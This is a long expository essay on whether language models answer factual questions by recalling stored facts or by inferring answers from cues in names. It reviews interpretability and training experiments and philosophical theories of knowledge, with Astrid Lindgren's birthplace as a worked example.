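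Their test of confidence is also stricter for some relations than for others. Birthplace has only five wordings, and a prediction must appear for all of them to count as confident. Country of origin has 16, and a prediction needs to appear for only five.

The cue filters miss many predictions that don't rest on stored facts. Among GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects, 1,771 triggered no filter, compared with 8,352 that triggered exactly one. The model couldn't have stored facts about these subjects, so something else must have suggested the answers. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec.

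The same filters select the exact recall cases, so some of those will also contain cues. Two of the paper's own examples look doubtful. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, which weakens the case that GPT-2 XL must have recalled Thomas Ong's citizenship. The model also correctly places the music genre Shibuya-kei in Japan, but Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so the name itself is a cue. PRISM has no name filter for subjects that aren't people. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that the existing filters miss some cues.

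Page views are meant to catch what the filters miss, but they measure interest in a subject, not how often the training text stated a particular fact about it. Even that frequency is an imperfect guide to whether a model has stored the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency predicts correct answers well in many languages, but that models also get some rare facts right. Those answers could come from memory or from cues. The same uncertainty applies to the 193 CounterFact prompts with few page views and no detected cue.

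PRISM also covers only seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation, and what a city is the capital of. Six of these have places as answers, and names often suggest places. Saynova and colleagues chose the seven relations partly because each can be worded in several ways that put the subject first and the answer last. The results may not hold for facts such as who wrote a book or when a battle took place, where the name is usually less of a clue to the answer.

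### When a memory and a cue both act

PRISM leaves out the kind of case that started the discussion. Astrid Lindgren is a popular subject, so a model may well have stored where she was born, but the filters will exclude her if her name suggests Sweden to the model. Correct answers to the 338 CounterFact prompts with both a popular subject and a cue could likewise have come from recall or from a heuristic, so it would be unjustified to give them all either label.

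Poerner and colleagues gave BERT a subject's name, a vector representing the subject, or both. When BERT received only the vector for Sylvia Lopez, it correctly gave her native language as French. When it also received her name, it answered Spanish, so the name overrode information that was enough to produce the right answer. Across LAMA, however, BERT did better with both, scoring 36.2%, compared with 29.2% with names alone and 29.1% with vectors alone. The vectors came from outside the model, so they aren't facts stored in BERT's weights, but the result shows that a cue and specific information about a subject can jointly determine an answer.

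Researchers can also control the cue directly by inventing people and training a model on texts about them. Wang and colleagues did this with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. They gave each invented person six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, and wrote 50 texts about each of the 10,000 people in the training set. They also set how strongly surnames predicted the attributes. At a setting of 0, a surname gave no information about them, while at 0.9, an attribute matched the one assigned to the surname at least nine times in ten. They then trained the models to answer questions and to say "I don't know" when asked about people the texts didn't cover.

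As surnames became more predictive, the models less often refused to answer questions about strangers. They also gave fewer correct answers about people from the training texts, and larger models did no better. It isn't obvious why recall fell, since a model that relied entirely on surnames would still be right about nine times in ten at the 0.9 setting. Training the models to say "I don't know" about strangers may have led them to say it about people with similar names in the training texts, and the accuracy score gave no credit for those answers.

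The same paper analyzes simpler models mathematically and proves that, under certain conditions, a model can fit every training example exactly and still answer confidently about new cases wherever a cue is strongly predictive. This suggests that storing individual facts doesn't stop a model from using cues. Such a model could have memorized the birthplace of everyone in its training data and still answer that an unfamiliar person named Lindgren was born in Sweden.

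When a model guesses from a name, it can still be relying on stored facts, but about other people. GPT-2 XL probably linked Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy because it had learned about the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses such associations to predict nationality, by having a language model recall famous people who share a name and take a vote among their nationalities. If the model places Astrid Lindgren in Sweden because it remembers some other Swedish Lindgren, it gets the right answer without recalling anything about her.

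## How can one check whether a particular answer was recalled?

Researchers rarely know everything a model's training text contained about Astrid Lindgren, and the model could also guess the right answer from her name. Training a model on texts about invented people avoids both problems if their names are uninformative. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this with 100,000 invented people in *Physics of Language Models*. They drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random and independently, so the names gave no clue to the birth cities.

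One study trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies, one per person, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. A model that named the birth cities of people in the second half much more often than chance would have to be using their biographies, because nothing else in its training connected the names with the cities.

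### Stored but out of reach

A GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came right after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

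Accuracy rose when the texts about each person varied:

| Texts about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the same sentence order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer had an accuracy of about 2% until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model seems to have predicted that Anya Briar Forger worked at Meta Platforms from earlier details in her biography, such as her birth date and university. A question that contains only her name leaves those details out. In the model trained on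 five varied biographies per person, the probe almost always predicted the employer correctly before any of the attributes had appeared.

The weights of the one-biography model therefore held enough information to reproduce Forger's employer, but the model needed most of her biography to do so. One could call this a stored fact, since the combination of details is unique to her, but the model can't retrieve it from her name alone.

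Texts about other people can also make a fact easier to retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people to the training data, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Many texts describe Lindgren in different words, so a retrieval failure is less likely for her than for an obscure author.

### What could a model achieve without knowing the person?

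Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to find out when a model starts to learn about individuals. They wrote 25 wordings for each attribute and kept five of them out of training for each person, so that a model couldn't pass the test by repeating a sentence. They also calculated a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the best result possible for a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If birthplaces come evenly from 800 cities, such a model gives each city a probability of 1/800, and its loss is

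$$-\ln\frac{1}{800} = \ln 800 \approx 6.68$$

A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people, because the names themselves carry no information.

The models reached this baseline quickly, then stayed there for a while before improving. The delay grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the delay, the models developed the attention patterns they later used to retrieve people's attributes from their names. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the delay disappeared.

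As the models began to learn about people in the training texts, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in them. Their loss on 16,000 such people rose above the baseline, which means they did worse than if they had given every possible answer equal probability. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned about. The names gave no clue to the answers, so the wrong answers didn't come from a real pattern, such as a link between surnames and nationality. A model's confidence about an invented person can therefore be a side effect of what it learned about other people.

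Lindgren's name is informative, so the fair baseline for her is how well a model could do from the name alone. Nobody can calculate that exactly for a model trained on web text, but one can estimate it by testing the model on invented Swedish names.

### Does the model recognise the subject?

A model may also have internal signals that show whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. For each direction, they then calculated a separation score:

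$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here *f* is the share of subjects for which the direction is active at the last token of the name. As a hypothetical example, a direction active for 90% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller Gemma model, the direction for unknown subjects was active for the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men", while the direction for known subjects was active for Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*.

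These directions affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost every question about unknown subjects and also refused one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening this direction also made the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to the name, while strengthening the "known" direction made them attend more. Affecting refusals required large changes, about twice the size of the model's normal activations in those layers.

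In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They concluded that features promoting a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar subjects suppress them. The model refused to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar to it. When the researchers strengthened the features for known subjects and answers, it named a seemingly random sport.

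The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known subjects and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. So the model can recognise a person and still guess the answer, and recognising Lindgren wouldn't show that it had recalled where she was born.

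Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions also had to be strong. Strengthening the features for unknown names was apparently not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also describes an internal signal of whether an answer is true, which depends on information flowing from the question to the answer in some cases and comes from the answer the model has just produced in others. Answers of the first kind are more accurate and tend to concern more popular subjects. That fits recall, but popular subjects are also more familiar, so this difference, like the recognition signals, may reflect familiarity with the subject rather than recall of the answer.

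### Do false answers use the same route?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether such signals reflect the truth of an answer. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned to associate Obama strongly with Chicago. According to the paper, the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it answered 3,506 correctly. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified a wrong answer as associated with the subject if its change was larger than the average change for correct answers. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

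Associated errors and correct answers looked similar inside the model. The states at the subject's name were about equally strong, information flowed from the name to the last token in the same layers, and the states at the last token overlapped. To quantify this, the researchers tested how well different signals could separate correct answers from errors. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance:

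| Signal in Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| State at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The answer's probability and the subject's popularity did not help detect associated errors. The model's internal states worked slightly better, so correct answers and associated errors aren't identical, but the evidence suggests that the model produces both in mostly the same way.

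Some of the similarity comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated when the errors depended on attention to the subject, so these errors were bound to show a strong flow of information from the subject. The researchers treat the effect of damaging the subject's state as independent confirmation, but that damage can reach the final position only through attention. The poor separation in the table is better evidence. The researchers also did not sort the correct answers by how much each depended on the subject, so that group may include guesses and answers based on names.

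Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but it also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind. Associated errors are also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular.

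A trace that shows the recall route in use is therefore evidence that the model drew on something it had learned about the subject, though not necessarily the fact being asked about. For Lindgren, "Sweden" might come from an association with her career or citizenship, just as "Chicago" came from an association with Obama's life after childhood.

### Checking the Lindgren answer

Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", and scores "Sweden" 6 points higher than "Norway". All the scores in this example are invented. Anyone who can query the model can reword the question or change the name. Measuring the gap between "Sweden" and "Norway" also requires access to the scores, and the later checks require access to the model's internal states.

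A simple first check is to reword the question, for example as "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" If the answer stays the same, the model probably isn't guessing at random, but it could be inferring the country from her name, which appears in every version. If the answer changes, the model may still have stored the fact, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store information that a question failed to retrieve.

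A harder test is to ask which town Lindgren was born in. Vimmerby can't be guessed from a Swedish-looking name, so a correct answer would show that the model has learned something about Lindgren in particular. But it may have learned only that Vimmerby has a theme park based on her books, not that she was born there. And even a model that has stored her birthplace may have produced "Sweden" from her name.

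The next check replaces Lindgren with invented people who have Swedish names. It needs more than one name because Zucchet and colleagues' models answered questions about unfamiliar people confidently. Suppose the experimenter tries 50 names and finds that "Sweden" leads "Norway" by 3.5 points on average. The model would answer "Sweden" for most of them, which shows that a Swedish name can be enough to produce that answer. The model may still have used more than the name for Lindgren. Her lead is 2.5 points larger, which multiplies the odds of "Sweden" over "Norway" by about 12, and a stored fact could account for the difference.

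Familiarity with a name could also make an answer look more like recall than it is. Ferrando and colleagues found that attribute-extracting heads attend more to a name the model recognises. If the model recognises Lindgren, those heads may just draw more on the Swedish cue in her name. A chat model might also refuse to answer about the invented people, which would have the same misleading effect. The experimenter can reduce the problem of refusals by using sentence completions and comparing scores.

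One can test whether the model can override such a cue by asking it about real people with misleading names. Tove Jansson had a Swedish name but was born in Finland, and the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović was born in Sweden to parents from the former Yugoslavia. If the model answers correctly for 18 out of 20 such people, it can use more than names. If it places most of them where their names suggest, there is less reason to think it recalled the answer about Lindgren.

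These results are about other people, so they don't show whether the model recalled Lindgren's birthplace. The model may even be more likely to have stored Jansson's birthplace than Lindgren's, because training changes the weights most when the model's prediction is poor. A model that relied on names would predict Jansson's birthplace poorly and Lindgren's well, so it could learn the exceptions and continue to rely on the name for people who fit the pattern.

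Tracing can show where Lindgren's extra 2.5 points come from. Noise would also remove the name cue, so the experimenter should instead replace her name with an invented Swedish name of the same token length. If restoring Lindgren's own state at the last subject token, in the middle layers, brings back 2 of the 2.5 points, that favours recall, because PRISM's clearest cases of recall depended on the same token position and layers. But the restored state carries everything the model has computed about her, including that she is familiar and that she was a Swedish author.

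To check for a general association, the experimenter can repeat the trace with a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren once went on holiday to". If restoring the hidden state at her name raises the probability of "Sweden" as much there as it does after "was born in", the model is probably using a broad link between Lindgren and Sweden. A much larger rise after "was born in" would be better evidence that the model has stored her birthplace, although those words might instead make it more responsive to any sign of nationality.

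The last check suppresses the suspected memory and leaves the name cue in place. One way is to run the original Lindgren prompt but replace her middle-layer states at the end of her name with the average of those from the 50 invented names. The average should keep what Swedish names have in common and lose most of what is specific to her. Since the name alone is enough to keep "Sweden" on top, the experimenter has to look at the size of the lead:

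| Lead after suppression | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 6 points | The replaced states did not add to the lead, or another route made up for their loss |
| About 3.5 points | Information specific to Lindgren had added about 2.5 points |
| About 0.5 points | The intervention damaged the name cue as well |

A fall to 3.5 points would be the best evidence so far that the model used something beyond the name. An unchanged lead would be harder to interpret, since models often have redundant paths to the same answer. The experimenter could then replace the states in more layers at once, but this would make the test less specific.

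Replacing the whole state also removes Lindgren's profession, her books and any sign that the model recognises her. Experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggest a narrower test. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly answered "Austin". Suppressing its Dallas features weakened its Texas features but barely affected the features that prompt it to name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For Lindgren, one would look for features tied to her birthplace, suppress them, and check that the features for Swedish names stayed active.

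Such features may not exist separately, and suppressing them can do more than remove their effect. Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which could push the model away from "Sweden" as well as remove support for it. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test. Changing the weights instead risks wider damage. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people destroyed much of what the models had learned about the old ones.

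The experimenter therefore needs to measure other answers before and after the suppression. Suppose the suppression lowers "Sweden" by 2.5 points after "Astrid Lindgren was born in", but the model still completes "Astrid Lindgren worked as" correctly and its answers about other Swedish authors don't change. A stored fact about her birthplace would then be the most likely source of those points. If the model also gets her occupation wrong, the suppression may only have prevented it from recognising her.

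## Does a right answer count as knowledge only if a stored fact produced it?

Suppose the checks show that a model used only Astrid Lindgren's name to answer that she was born in Sweden. The answer is still true, and the model gave it a high probability. But many people would deny that the model knows where she was born, because it would have given the same answer for almost anyone with a Swedish name. Whether they are right depends on what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true.

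Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, so someone knows a claim if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he hasn't counted them. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it.

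Gettier assumes that someone can have good reason to believe something false, as Smith does about Jones, and that good reasons for a claim are also good reasons for whatever a person deduces from it. Both assumptions are hard to give up, so philosophers began looking for another condition for knowledge.

### A causal connection to the fact

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, argued that such cases lack a causal connection between the belief and the fact that makes it true. He was discussing Gettier's other example, but the same explanation applies here, because the coins in Smith's own pocket make his conclusion true without influencing his belief in it. Goldman proposed that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected with the belief in an appropriate way, such as by perception, memory or sound inference.

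Suppose a traveller sees old lava around a mountain and correctly infers that the mountain once erupted. If the lava came from that eruption, she knows that it happened. But suppose someone had cleared all the lava away, and a century later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, put new lava there to make it look as if there had been one. Her inference would be just as reasonable and its conclusion just as true, but Goldman says she wouldn't know that the mountain had erupted, because the eruption would no longer be a cause of her belief.

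A causal chain from a fact to a belief isn't always enough for knowledge, either. In another of Goldman's examples, a reporter files a true story, but a misprint adds the word "not". A reader overlooks the "not" and believes what the reporter wrote. The fact led to his belief, but he is wrong about how, because he thinks the newspaper printed the truth. Goldman argues that someone who knows a fact by inference must get the important links in the chain right, and not by lucky guesses.

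Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge doesn't require people to remember their evidence. Someone who once read in an encyclopedia that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 still knows the year after forgetting where she read it, because memory has preserved the causal connection between the fact and her belief. By the same standard, a language model wouldn't need to identify the text it learned a fact from in order to know that fact.

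### Remembering and relearning

Goldman left it to scientists to describe how memory preserves a fact. Martin and Deutscher had already proposed a fuller theory of remembering events in *Remembering* (1966). As Michaelian and Robins explain in *Beyond the causal theory?*, the theory requires a causal connection between the original experience and the later recollection, sustained by a memory trace. The trace is a state that the experience leaves behind and that later helps produce the recollection.

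Martin and Deutscher used a case of relearning to show that a causal link to a past event isn't enough for remembering it, and Langland-Hassan retells the case in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. Kent experiences an event and describes it to his friend Gray. Kent then loses all memory of the event, and Gray tells him what happened. Later, Kent forgets that conversation too but can still describe the event. His original experience is a cause of what he now says, since without it Gray would have had nothing to tell him. But Kent doesn't remember the event, because the causal chain ran through Gray rather than through anything the experience had left in Kent.

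A model can have a similarly indirect link to a fact. Suppose one of its training passages reported that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. Along with thousands of passages about other people, this one helped teach the model to associate names like hers with Sweden, but the model retained nothing about her in particular. If it now answers "Sweden" from the name, her birth is a distant cause of the answer. The answer would count as recall if recall required only some causal link to the fact, but not if it required a trace of that particular fact.

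Kent's case also shows that knowing doesn't require remembering. He may well know what happened, because a friend told him the truth. Similarly, a model with an encyclopedia entry on Lindgren in its prompt can answer from the entry without recalling anything about her from its weights, and it would be odd to count that against the answer. The trace condition helps to decide whether an answer is a memory, but we would need a further argument to show that only a memory could be knowledge.

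Martin and Deutscher's condition doesn't require the memory trace to be in one place. They even imagined creatures that remember by carrying metal boxes, an example that Sutton and Windhorst (2009) discuss in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. A causal theorist can therefore accept the evidence that a model needs several layers to recall a fact. But the theory still requires a state specific to Lindgren and her birthplace, however widely that state is spread across the weights.

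Langland-Hassan discusses a more serious objection to the causal theory, which is that several past experiences can shape a single trace, so it is unclear how the trace could connect a recollection to one of them. Language models are an extreme case, because a great many training passages adjust the same weights. But the objection is weaker for facts than for events. Someone who read Lincoln's birth year in three books can know it even if the memory isn't connected to any particular one.

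There are other reasons not to apply a theory of remembered events too strictly to a model. According to *Representing the past*, Martin and Deutscher held that a trace must be a structural analogue of the past event, and philosophers still disagree about this. A model learned about Lindgren's birth from text, not by witnessing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that one theory may not fit every kind of memory.

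### Four answers

The argument against counting the name-based answer as knowledge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's answer is knowledge only if it depends in the right way on a fact that the model has retained.
2. A heuristic answer, such as one based on the look of a name, doesn't depend on a retained fact in that way.
3. So a heuristic answer isn't knowledge, even when it is true.

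Applied to four kinds of answer, it gives these results:

| How the model answered | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | "Finland" for Tove Jansson, whose name suggests Sweden | May be knowledge |
| Name cue alone | "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, with nothing stored about her | Not knowledge |
| Recall and name cue together | "Sweden" for Lindgren, with her birthplace stored as well | Depends on what "in the right way" means |
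| Recall of a false association | "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace | Not knowledge, because the answer is false |

The first premise is wrong as a claim about knowledge in general. The traveller who saw the lava knew about the eruption without having a stored fact about it. The premise is more plausible for facts that one can neither observe nor infer. Whether Lindgren's country of birth is such a fact depends on how well one could infer it from her name.

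Goldman's own theory leaves some room for counting a name-based answer as knowledge, because it allows for knowledge when the fact and the belief have a common cause. If a friend says on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he does, his intention causes both the trip and the listener's belief about it. Names can work the same way. A family living in Sweden will probably have its children there and give them Swedish names, so a name-based answer has a causal connection to the facts that the second load of lava lacked.

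Lindgren is a less tidy example because she was born Astrid Ericsson and got the name Lindgren by marriage. Someone who assumed she had inherited a Swedish surname from Swedish parents would name the right country but, like the newspaper reader, would rely on a false assumption. A model may not make even that inference. If it has learned only that such names go with Sweden, it is hard to see which part of its processing would count as reconstructing the causal chain.

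When recall and a name cue act together, a causal theorist has good reason to count the answer as knowledge. Goldman compares a belief with several causes to a four-legged table that gets a fifth leg. The new leg helps hold up the table, even though the table would have stood without it. Similarly, a stored fact can help cause the answer "Sweden" even if the name alone would have produced it. In a related example, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks that both Jones and Brown do. He is wrong about Brown, but he still knows that someone owns one, because his grounds about Jones are true and sufficient. A stored fact that could have produced "Sweden" unaided would meet this standard, but one that only slightly raised the probability of that answer might not.

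False associations can also lead to true answers. Suppose a model has stored that Lindgren was born in Stockholm, when she was born in Vimmerby, and answers "Sweden" on that basis. The answer is true and depends on something the model learned about her, but it follows from a falsehood, as Smith's conclusion about the coins did. That suggests it isn't knowledge, though plenty of people would say that someone with this mistaken idea does know which country Lindgren was born in. Under Goldman's theory, a belief based partly on a false ground can still be knowledge if the other grounds are strong enough without it, so the verdict depends on what else the model has stored. Causal tracing with the country question would probably make this case look like ordinary recall, but asking for the town would expose the error.

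### Could a name be reliable enough?

Goldman later developed another theory, process reliabilism, in which a belief is justified if a highly reliable kind of process produced it. The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* quotes his summary, which mentions "truth-ratios", the share of a process's results that are true. A reliabilist could in principle accept a belief based on a name cue. If 98 of every 100 people with names like Lindgren's were born in Sweden, inferring the birthplace from the name might be reliable enough.

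The ratio of true answers depends on how one describes the process. Inferring Sweden from a Swedish-looking name may be right 98% of the time, inferring any country from any name 75%, and answering questions about birthplaces 60% (all invented figures). The model's answer about Lindgren fits all three descriptions. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution to it. Causal tracing could help a little because it can show which answers come from the same process inside the model, though someone still has to count how many of them are true.

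The studies of heuristic answers don't measure how often such answers are right. Saynova and colleagues drew their heuristic answers from prompts about invented people, for whom no country is correct. The French-speaking actors in *E-BERT* show that names can mislead a model, but they are illustrations, not a random sample. A reliabilist would want to see a model's name-based answers about a large, representative set of real people.

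Recall doesn't automatically pass a reliabilist's test either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, some of Llama-3-8B's false answers depended strongly on the subject. Even if all of the model's correct answers had used the same route as these, that route would have been right only 3,506 times out of 4,912, or about 71%. The prompts covered many relations and were hard for the model, so this figure can't be fairly compared with the accuracy of guessing a country from a name. Still, a reliabilist can't assume that drawing on learned associations is the more dependable method.

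High reliability may not be enough for knowledge, however. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows it before the draw. Her evidence is about tickets in general, and it would be the same if hers were the winner. The name "Lindgren" likewise gives evidence about people with that name in general. A critic of reliabilism can say that the model is likely to be right when it answers "Sweden" without knowing anything about this particular author.

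### What if Lindgren had been born elsewhere?

The lottery example suggests a different condition, sensitivity, which requires that the person wouldn't have believed the claim if it had been false. Suppose Lindgren had been born in Norway and her parents had then taken her home to Sweden. She would probably have had the same name, and a model that relied on it would still have answered "Sweden", so its actual answer is insensitive. The texts about her would presumably have mentioned Norway, and a model that relied on recall would have learned that.

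For an answer with both sources, sensitivity can give a different verdict from the causal theory. In the invented example from the previous section, "Sweden" led "Norway" by 6 points, of which the name supplied 3.5 and information specific to Lindgren 2.5. Suppose the 2.5 points came from a stored fact about her birthplace. If she had been born in Norway and the stored fact had favoured "Norway" by the same amount, the scores would have been

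$$3.5 - 2.5 = 1$$

"Sweden" would still have led by 1 point, so the model would have answered wrongly. Its actual answer is therefore insensitive, even though a stored fact contributed to it. A causal theorist can still call the answer knowledge, because that fact was a cause and would have put "Sweden" ahead of "Norway" even without the name.

Tracing can't settle whether an answer is sensitive, because it examines a finished model, and sensitivity depends on how a model trained on different texts would have answered if the fact had been different. The best evidence comes from experiments that control the training text, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's with invented people. If their random draw had given Anya Forger another birth city, her biographies would have named that city, and a model that learned from them would very likely have answered differently. For real people, the nearest substitute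 is the test with misleading names such as Jansson's, though it doesn't show how the model would have answered about Lindgren if the facts about her had been different.

A safety condition instead requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Lindgren's parents farmed near Vimmerby, so she could not easily have been born abroad. Even an answer based on her name seems safe if one considers only her. It seems much less safe if similar cases include other people with Swedish names, since many Swedes emigrated to the United States and had children there. The answer's safety therefore depends on which cases count as similar, much as reliability depends on how one describes the process.

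Rewording a question helps test whether the answer is safe. If a model answers "Sweden" to one wording and "Norway" to another, its right answer was lucky, whether or not a stored fact produced it. An answer that stays the same across wordings may still be unsafe if the model inferred it from the name.

### What the experiments leave out

On a causal theory of knowledge, a right answer counts as knowledge only if two causal links hold. The fact must have led to the stored association, through people who wrote about it and texts the model trained on, and the stored association must have produced the answer. Causal tracing, attention knockout and suppression provide evidence only about the second link. If an encyclopedia misprinted a birthplace and the model learned the mistake, a trace could look just like one for a true fact. Studying the first link requires research on training data, such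 as Chang and colleagues' attempt to find the passages that influence an answer.

Findings about location matter much less. A causal theory of knowledge doesn't depend on whether layer 6 or layer 17 supplies "Sweden", so the poor match between tracing and editing doesn't affect it, and a successful edit doesn't support it. A causal theorist most needs evidence that separates information about Lindgren from information about Swedish names. The comparison between exact recall and heuristic answers is therefore relevant, despite the flaws in how Saynova and colleagues formed the groups.

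Judging by a survey of philosophers and computer scientists, hardly anyone thinks knowledge has to come from a separate store. A fact's location in the model would matter to someone who did.

### Five definitions for language models

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models and asked 105 people what they thought of them. About half of the respondents considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They rated each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement:

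| Definition | What a model needs besides a true answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence, and beliefs that fit together | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified belief | High confidence and a rationale | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Basic knowledge | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | High confidence, caused only by an aim at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
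| Useful belief | Probable success on relevant related claims | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

High confidence here means the model strongly prefers an answer to the alternatives, so a confident heuristic answer is a belief. It could even be knowledge under the first definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell. A model that infers "Sweden" from Lindgren's name may also say that she was born in Europe and outside Norway, so its beliefs fit together. Sartwell excludes lucky guesses because he thinks a guess isn't a belief, but that doesn't exclude a confident answer based on a name.

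The first definition is also very demanding because it requires a model to believe everything that follows from a claim and nothing that contradicts it. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers conclude that, by this definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, usually meaning mammals in general, and we don't normally conclude that they don't know platypuses are mammals. The model's answers do count as knowledge under the definition based on useful belief, which requires only that the model probably gets related claims right.

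Under these two definitions, the tests with reworded, reversed and related questions matter most, and how the model produced its answer doesn't matter. If a model answers "Sweden" but then names the wrong continent, that counts against it whether or not it recalled the country.

To test whether a model's belief is justified, Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing the claim to training text that states it or checking the model's step-by-step reasoning. Llama passed the reasoning test on platypuses because it correctly listed their mammalian features. But the explanation a model gives on request may not describe what caused its answer. A model could get "Sweden" from Lindgren's name and then write a plausible paragraph about her childhood in Småland. Tracing a claim to training text is closer to a causal theory, although the model may not have learned the fact from that text. Fierro and colleagues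 also credit the definition to Robert Nozick, which is odd because he is best known for replacing justification with a sensitivity condition.

The virtue definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from Linda Zagzebski, is the most popular in the survey and the closest to the argument about stored facts. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the convicted man for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person, though his good work didn't bring about that result. Fierro and colleagues propose that interpretability research might apply this idea to models by telling factual recall apart from guessing.

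It isn't obvious that recalling a fact is virtuous and inferring it from a name isn't. A careful detective might infer where someone grew up from their name and be willing to revise the conclusion. Fierro and colleagues mention, as a step in the right direction, an experiment that discards answers a model can give without critical parts of the question. That removes answers based on the wording around a subject, but it could easily keep those based on the subject's name, because the name is one of the critical parts. The word "only" is also a problem, because if relying on a name isn't aiming at the truth, a model that used both a stored fact and a name would fail, even though the stored fact alone would have produced the answer.

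The survey provides only indirect support for the view that knowledge excludes guesswork, since respondents preferred definitions that rule out lucky guesses. The researchers didn't ask them about a confident answer based on a name, and presented the definitions through an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent either profession.

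### If models have no beliefs

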